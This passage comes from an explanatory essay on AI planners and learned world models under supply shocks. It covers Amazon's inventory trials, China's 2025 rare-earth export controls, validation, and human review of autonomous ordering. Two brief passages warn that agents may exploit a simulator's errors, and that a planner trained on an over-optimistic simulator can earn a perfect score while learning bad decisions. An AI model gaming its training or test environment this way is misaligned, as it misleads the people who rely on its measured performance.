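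The test should then include an announcement that the ban has ended. A model that has learned from the text should immediately predict deliveries from the old supplier again, although it has observed none since the ban began. If the model raises its forecast only after a trial order arrives, it hasn't learned from the text, and a planner relying on it would miss the reopened route, just as DreamerV2 missed the route over the safe lava.

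## Does the grounding carry over to real high-stakes decisions?

Planners that rely on a model of their environment have worked outside games and simulators, both for restocking online shops and for controlling robots. Neither kind has faced a sudden policy change, and a ban would break different assumptions in each.

### Restocking at Amazon

Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained a neural network to decide how many units of each product Amazon should order every week. The system contains no language model. Its simulator replays weekly records of 80,000 products from 2017 to 2019. For each product and week, the records supply the demand D, the selling price p and the purchase cost c, while a forecast supplies the delivery time. The network chooses an order a, and the simulator calculates the rest:

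stock before sales = last week's stock + orders arriving this week

stock after sales = max(0, stock before sales − D)

reward = p × min(D, stock before sales) − c × a

Because these are simple formulas, the training program can calculate how a slightly larger order in one week would have changed the total reward, and adjust the network accordingly. The records understate demand for periods when a product was out of stock, so the researchers added an estimate of lost sales. They multiplied the number of people who viewed the product's page during those periods by the usual share of viewers who buy.

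The method assumes that Amazon's orders don't affect demand, delivery times, prices or costs. If that's true, the method can use the same past weeks to score any ordering rule, including one that nobody has tried.

In the real-world trial, the researchers randomly assigned 10,000 products to the network or to Amazon's existing system for 26 weeks. Products managed by the network had about 12% less inventory, with a margin of error of 6 points, and no detectable difference in revenue.

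The first simulator assumed that suppliers deliver every order in full. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2023), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, replaced this with a learned model of deliveries. In their formulation, a supplier can send at most U units, and the quantity arriving j weeks after an order of a units is

min(U, a) × ρⱼ

where ρⱼ is the share of the shipment that arrives in that week. They trained the delivery model on orders for 250,000 products. In two further trials, each lasting several months, a network trained with it earned 3.5% and 2.7% more reward than the existing system. In simulation, the same kind of network had beaten a simpler ordering rule by 18%. The baselines may differ, so these figures don't measure exactly how much of the gain was lost in the real world, but a firm shouldn't expect to keep all of a simulated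 gain.

The delivery model had learned only from orders placed by earlier systems, but it was about as accurate for the new network's orders as for the old system's. The trial therefore supports using a learned model to evaluate a new decision rule, at least while suppliers behave as before.

*DeepStock* (2026) describes a related approach that Alibaba has used. The pilot covered 10% of the company's international products. Compared with the other 90%, their average stockout rate fell by 0.83% and the time to sell through stock fell by 9.5 days. Alibaba chose the pilot products because they had problems, so some of them would probably have improved anyway. The company later extended the system to all its international products and 87% of its domestic ones.

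#### What a ban would break

The delivery formula can represent a ban by setting U to zero. But the trained network predicts arrivals directly, without estimating U, so someone would have to override its predictions for the banned supplier. Its training and test data also end on 1 February 2020, before the pandemic disrupted supply chains worldwide.

The assumption that orders don't affect outside conditions would fail too. Suppose the factory's substitute supplier has 60 parts a week to sell and promises them to the first buyer that qualifies its parts. If the factory starts a week late, it may get nothing, but a replay of past deliveries would still show 60 parts a week and count only 60 parts as lost to the delay. Small buyers of ordinary goods can often ignore such effects, but after a ban even a small buyer may be competing for a scarce supply.

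A further problem is statistical. Madeka and colleagues proved that past data can reliably score many ordering rules if products are independent samples. For N products and M candidate rules, with probability 1 − δ, the error as a share of the largest possible range of total reward is at most

√( ln(2M/δ) / (2N) )

With 80,000 products, a million candidate rules and 95% confidence, the bound is about 1%. But a ban can stop deliveries of thousands of products at once. If all 80,000 products moved together, they would count as one sample and the bound would be 296%, which is uninformative. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024) identifies the same difficulty with limits on warehouse capacity, which apply to a whole facility. Amazon therefore has only one history of these limits to test against, however many products it sells.

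Amazon's researchers have since studied problems closer to the factory's. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, include dual sourcing, in which a firm can buy the same item from two suppliers. Liu, Liu and Eisenach (2025), in *Deep RL Dual Sourcing Inventory Management with Supply and Capacity Risk Awareness*, focus on reducing supply risk. A planner can learn from past records how to balance two suppliers that are sometimes late, but those records are less useful when the law stops one supplier completely and every other buyer turns to the second.

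### Robots that learn in the real world

*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) trained Dreamer agents on physical robots without a simulator. In about an hour, a four-legged robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk. When the researchers then pushed it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get up again quickly. Two robot arms learned to pick up and place objects using camera images, and their performance approached that of people operating the arms remotely.

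More recent systems need less practice on the robot. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that V-JEPA 2, with only 62 hours of robot data, could plan how to handle new objects in settings it hadn't trained on. Along with Grounded World Model's results on a real robot arm, this is good evidence that a learned world model can control a real machine.

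These results depend on stable physics. A push changes the robot's position and speed but doesn't change gravity, and an unfamiliar cup falls the same way as a familiar one. A ban, however, changes the result of the same action. A government may also change its rules because buyers have found a way around them, whereas physics doesn't change in response to the robot's plans.

### China's rare-earth controls in 2025

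Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the powerful magnets in electric motors. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. Its 2025 export controls show what a planner would have faced in a real policy shock.

On 2 April, the United States announced new tariffs, including 34% on Chinese goods. Two days later, China's commerce ministry and customs administration issued Announcement No. 18, which required export licences for seven rare earths and related products, including some magnets. The rule took effect immediately and applied to all countries. China also announced a 34% tariff on American goods the same day.

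Exports fell sharply, even though a licensing rule isn't formally a ban. According to Chinese customs data, magnet exports in May were about 1,240 tonnes, roughly three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week that month because it lacked magnets. In early June, the European car-parts association CLEPA reported that firms had submitted hundreds of licence applications since April and that only about a quarter appeared to have been granted. After trade talks in Geneva and London, magnet exports recovered to more than 5,500 tonnes in July.

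A buyer that had nearly run out would naturally try to build a reserve. But the *Financial Times* reported in August that Chinese officials had warned foreign companies against stockpiling and were limiting the amounts they approved.

China announced its next round of controls on 9 October. Announcement No. 61 was due to extend licensing on 1 December to certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare-earth materials accounted for at least 0.1% of their value. It exempted humanitarian uses such as emergency medical care. President Trump responded on 10 October by threatening an additional 100% tariff. After he and President Xi met on 30 October, China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026. The suspension didn't cover the April licensing rule.

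#### What earlier data couldn't teach

| What a planner needed to know | Why records from before April 2025 didn't contain it |
|---|---|
| How many licences officials would grant, and how quickly | These products hadn't needed such licences |
| Whether a large order would help | Ordinary orders didn't lead officials to limit supply |
| How many other buyers would want the same substitute | Those buyers could still use their Chinese suppliers |
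| Whether the rules would cover goods made in other countries | China hadn't applied a rule like the 0.1% threshold to rare earths |
| How long each rule would last | The negotiations hadn't happened |

China had already begun licensing exports of two other metals, gallium and germanium, in August 2023, and recorded no exports of them that month. A planner given this precedent could have predicted that magnet exports would stop at first and partly recover later, but it couldn't have calculated the approval rate for magnets.

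The factory's best choice could depend on that missing number. Suppose its old supplier needs a licence, and officials have 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to consider the application. If approval takes three weeks, deliveries can resume in week 4 and the factory can use all 1,000 parts without a substitute. If approval takes nine weeks, the first 100 parts arrive in week 10. Even with the substitute, the factory then uses only 580 parts in the ten weeks, because its line can't use more than 100 in the final week.

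To simplify further, suppose that the licence either arrives after three weeks or doesn't arrive within the ten weeks. Starting qualification immediately loses the equivalent of 40 parts, as in the earlier example, and gains 240 parts if there is no licence. It is therefore worth doing if the chance of no licence is above 40/240, or one in six. Going by CLEPA's figures, the chance was probably well above that in spring 2025, but those figures weren't available on the day the ministry published the rule.

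A language-model planner could have read the announcement and sensibly recommended applying for a licence while qualifying a substitute. A world model trained on ordinary deliveries would have added little to this advice unless someone supplied plausible approval rates and times. A simulator could have shown that these two numbers mattered most, but its developers would also have had to guess them.

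### Why validation is hard

With only one ban, nobody can separate the planner's skill from luck. If the factory starts qualification at once and the licence arrives after three weeks, it has used the equivalent of 40 parts for no gain, but starting may still have been the right decision. Waiting would have led to a better outcome in that case, even though it may have been the worse decision.

A longer track record would reduce the uncertainty only slowly. If a planner handled eight comparable bans without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to about 5% would take 59 consecutive successes. Both figures hold only if the bans are independent and alike, but the rare-earth controls of April and October differed in scope and were part of the same trade dispute.

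Amazon could repeat its trials with thousands of products. A firm under a ban could also assign some products to a planner and others to its staff, but both groups might need the same substitute supplier, in which case an order for one group would leave less for the other. Even without this interference, the firm would learn only how the planner performed in that one ban.

Results also arrive late. A buyer that responded to the April rule by investing in a magnet factory outside China might need years to find out whether the investment paid off. By then, its planner would probably be using a different language model, so the result would apply to a system no longer in use.

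People may also change their behaviour in response to predictions about them. If many firms use the same planner, it may direct them all to the same substitute and cause a shortage. Officials may respond to stockpiling by reducing licences. The Lucas critique therefore applies to testing as well as planning, because a planner that worked well when one firm used it might do badly once competitors adopted it.

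### The argument for practising in a world model

The difficulty of real trials is also the main argument for world models. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Sherry Yang (2026) argues that agents became very good at games, mathematics and coding because they could easily try many actions. In robotics and science, each action may be slow, expensive or dangerous. She proposes that agents should practice mostly in a learned world model and occasionally act in the real world, using the real results to improve both the agent and the model.

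Her world model has three parts. One predicts what happens next, another predicts the reward, and a third generates realistic tasks. She would also have it predict how much time and money each action takes, so that an agent could try quick, cheap actions before slow ones. For the factory, the agent would ask for a quotation before paying engineers to qualify a part.

Sherry Yang argues that delayed results make direct learning difficult because training may have changed the agent many times before a result arrives. Standard methods correct for this by weighting each old action by how much more or less likely the current agent is to choose it. These changes multiply, so if each update makes an action 10% more likely, its weight after 50 updates is about 117, and a few old results can dominate training. Limiting the weights prevents this but can leave the agent with almost nothing to learn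 from. If its predictions are good enough, a world model avoids the delay by providing results immediately.

She also objects to three alternatives. Agents that imitate experts often fail in unfamiliar situations, agents that learn only from fixed records must be cautious about anything the records don't cover, and simulators written by people leave out details of the real world. All three objections have some force for trade, but the one about simulators is less convincing for the parts of a factory that people understand well. Amazon's system, which combined a written stock equation with learned forecasts, worked in real trials.

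In her paper, she acknowledges several problems that would matter in a ban. Agents may exploit the simulator's errors, and rare but serious failures are hard to model. Where data are scarce, a model may fail to predict anything it hasn't observed. She proposes estimating uncertainty and continually checking the model against real results. In her scaling experiment, training error was still falling as video models grew from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. This suggests that larger models would predict video better, but doesn't show that they would lead to better decisions.

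According to her, the best test of a world model is how well an agent trained in it performs in the real world without further training. This test works for a robot that can attempt a task hundreds of times. A factory can't repeat an export ban hundreds of times, so world models are hardest to test in the situations where they would be most useful for practice.

### Benchmarks and regulation

In *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging whether a world model is fit for safety-critical use. They list tests of video quality, physical common sense and robot manipulation. A model can score well on these despite weak physical reasoning or poor performance when conditions change. None of the tests they discuss concerns an export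 ban or a supply chain, and success in Semi-Sim wouldn't show that a model is fit for safety-critical use.

The brief describes a danger in using the same learned model to train and test a system. If the model underestimates how easily a car skids in rain, the car may learn to drive too fast and still pass the test. Similarly, if simulated officials approve every licence within three weeks, a planner can learn to ignore substitutes and still get a perfect score. Testing more cases in that simulator would repeat the mistake.

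Tran describes evidence that video models have a problem similar to the grounding gap in language. In one benchmark study, how realistic a model's videos looked was essentially unrelated to how well the model understood physics.

She also points out that the US Defense Department's testing manual requires evaluating AI systems under hostile conditions but doesn't cover whether the simulated world used for training is trustworthy. She warns that some latent world models discard information in ways that people can't inspect, so a failure may become visible only after the system acts. She suggests, among other measures, monitoring systems in use and letting separate software stop them.

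Until better tests exist, Zhang and colleagues recommend continued field testing, independent evaluators who choose the test conditions themselves, and human oversight where the stakes are highest. They also want a dated record of what a system perceived, inferred and did. For a purchasing planner, this record would include the version of the government notice it read and its delivery forecast.

The authors disclose that HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google, and that co-author Fei-Fei Li runs World Labs, a company that builds world models. These interests are a reason to be cautious about the brief's claims of large economic benefits. They are less of a reason to doubt its conclusion that current tests are inadequate, because that conclusion doesn't help a company sell the technology for critical uses.

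### Testing before trusting

#### Replaying past shocks

A firm could test a planner on an earlier shock by giving it the information available that day and asking what it would do. For the rare-earth controls, the test could begin on 4 April 2025 with the text of Announcement No. 18 and the firm's stock records from that morning. The firm would then reveal each later notice and delivery when the test reached the date it became available. The planner would have to commit to each decision and forecast before seeing what came next.

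The cut-off must apply to the language model as well as the documents. A model trained on news from late 2025 may have learned that China suspended the October controls, and telling it to ignore this doesn't remove the information from its weights. The safest option is a model whose training data end before the shock, but it may be much weaker than the one the firm wants to use. The firm could test a newer model by changing the names and details of the countries, though the model might still match the altered case to the real episode.

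A replay also has to estimate what would have happened if the firm had acted differently. This is straightforward for the firm's own stock but harder for other people's decisions, since the records don't show whether officials would have granted a licence for a larger order. Amazon's assumption that outside conditions stay the same is reasonable for some small orders and wrong for others. The test should therefore give a range of results under different assumptions about how officials and other buyers respond.

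Forecasts are easier to score than decisions because they can be checked against actual deliveries. If a planner gives a shipment a 75% chance of arriving and it arrives, the squared error is (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. If it doesn't arrive, the error is 0.5625. Averaging these errors over many suppliers would show whether the planner's stated confidence was justified. But the forecasts would all concern the same shock, so a hundred of them would provide much less evidence than a hundred independent tests.

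#### Running in parallel

The firm could also run the planner alongside its staff without letting it place orders. Each week, the planner would record its forecasts and recommendations before anyone knew the results. The results therefore couldn't be in the language model's training data, and the test would use the firm's real, incomplete records.

The firm could run the planner several times on the same information to check whether its advice is consistent, and so catch a problem like agent bullwhip before it costs money. Staff could also count false alarms, such as recommendations to replace a supplier after one late delivery.

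The main disadvantage is that a firm might wait years for a ban. Smaller disruptions would give some evidence in the meantime, but good performance during a port strike wouldn't prove that a planner could interpret export law. And when staff rejected the planner's advice, the firm would still have to estimate what would have happened if they had followed it.

#### Tracing a failure to its cause

When a planner does badly, the firm needs to know which errors in the world model mattered. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to identify them, starting from a run in which an agent did worse in the real environment than in its world model.

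1. The method selects some time steps and replaces what really happened there with the world model's version.
2. It reruns the sequence and measures how much the result changes.
3. It repeats this with different combinations of steps. Each step's share of the blame, called its Shapley value, is its average effect across those combinations.
4. To save time, it first tests long blocks of steps, discards those with no effect and divides the rest into smaller blocks.

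In one example, an agent scored 21 points in its model of the video game Pong but only 15 when the screen sometimes went black. Only two of the 15 blackout steps caused the drop, which appeared more than 50 steps later. An ordinary measure of prediction error would have flagged all 15 steps.

The factory could apply the same accounting to its assumptions. Suppose its simulator predicted that qualifying the substitute would take six weeks and that the substitute would then deliver 60 parts a week. If qualification took seven weeks and the substitute delivered only 30 parts a week, the factory would receive 90 parts instead of 240.

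| Assumption replaced with the simulator's figure | Parts from the substitute | Gain over the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90 | 0 |
| Qualification time only | 120 | 30 |
| Weekly deliveries only | 180 | 90 |
| Both | 240 | 150 |

Restoring the qualification time adds 30 parts if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, for an average of 45. Restoring the weekly deliveries adds 90 if it comes first and 120 if it comes second, for an average of 105. The error about deliveries therefore accounts for 105 of the 150 missing parts, and the firm should improve that estimate first.

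This works because anyone can recalculate the factory's stock. Li and colleagues likewise tested their method on pairs of simulators, one of which represented the real world. After an actual ban, nobody can rerun the supplier's or the government's decisions from a different starting point. The method's guarantees also require that only a few steps matter and that their errors shift the result in the same direction. A planner that overestimated both deliveries and customer demand would violate the second condition because the two errors would partly cancel.

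### Advice or authority?

People decide whether to act on an advisory planner's recommendations, while an autonomous planner places orders itself. Amazon's trials are good evidence for autonomy in routine restocking. People can't carefully consider every weekly order for so many products, most mistakes are small, and the firm can learn from the next week's results. In the Beer Game, trained agents also kept costs well below those of student teams, so human control doesn't always lead to better decisions.

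A ban strengthens the case for human review, because an order through a third country may be illegal and a large purchase of the wrong parts may be impossible to reverse. Review also takes little time compared with the delays in the supply chain. In the factory example, a week's delay loses 60 parts, so two working days of review would lose roughly 24. The review would be worth that loss if it had a reasonable chance of preventing a breach of export law or a mistake that would lose hundreds of parts.

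A planner that only gives advice also carries risks. Managers may approve whatever a fluent planner recommends, especially if it has been right for months. They may also delay an urgent decision because each department is waiting for another. Human review adds little if the reviewer sees only the planner's explanation, so the reviewer should also receive the stock forecast, its assumptions and the result of at least one alternative plan. Somebody should be responsible for deciding by a fixed date.

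The firm can give the planner different authority for different actions. The planner could ask suppliers to reconfirm capacity, request quotations and prepare licence applications without approval, since these actions cost little and are mostly reversible. Ordinary restocking could remain automatic within spending limits. After a new government notice or an unexplained missed delivery, the firm would stop automatic orders from the affected suppliers until a buyer and a lawyer had reviewed the case. The planner could keep ordering unaffected goods so that the whole factory wouldn't have to stop.

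Good results from a parallel run could justify higher spending limits for routine orders, but they wouldn't by themselves justify letting the planner choose a new trade route during a ban, because the run might never have included a comparable decision.
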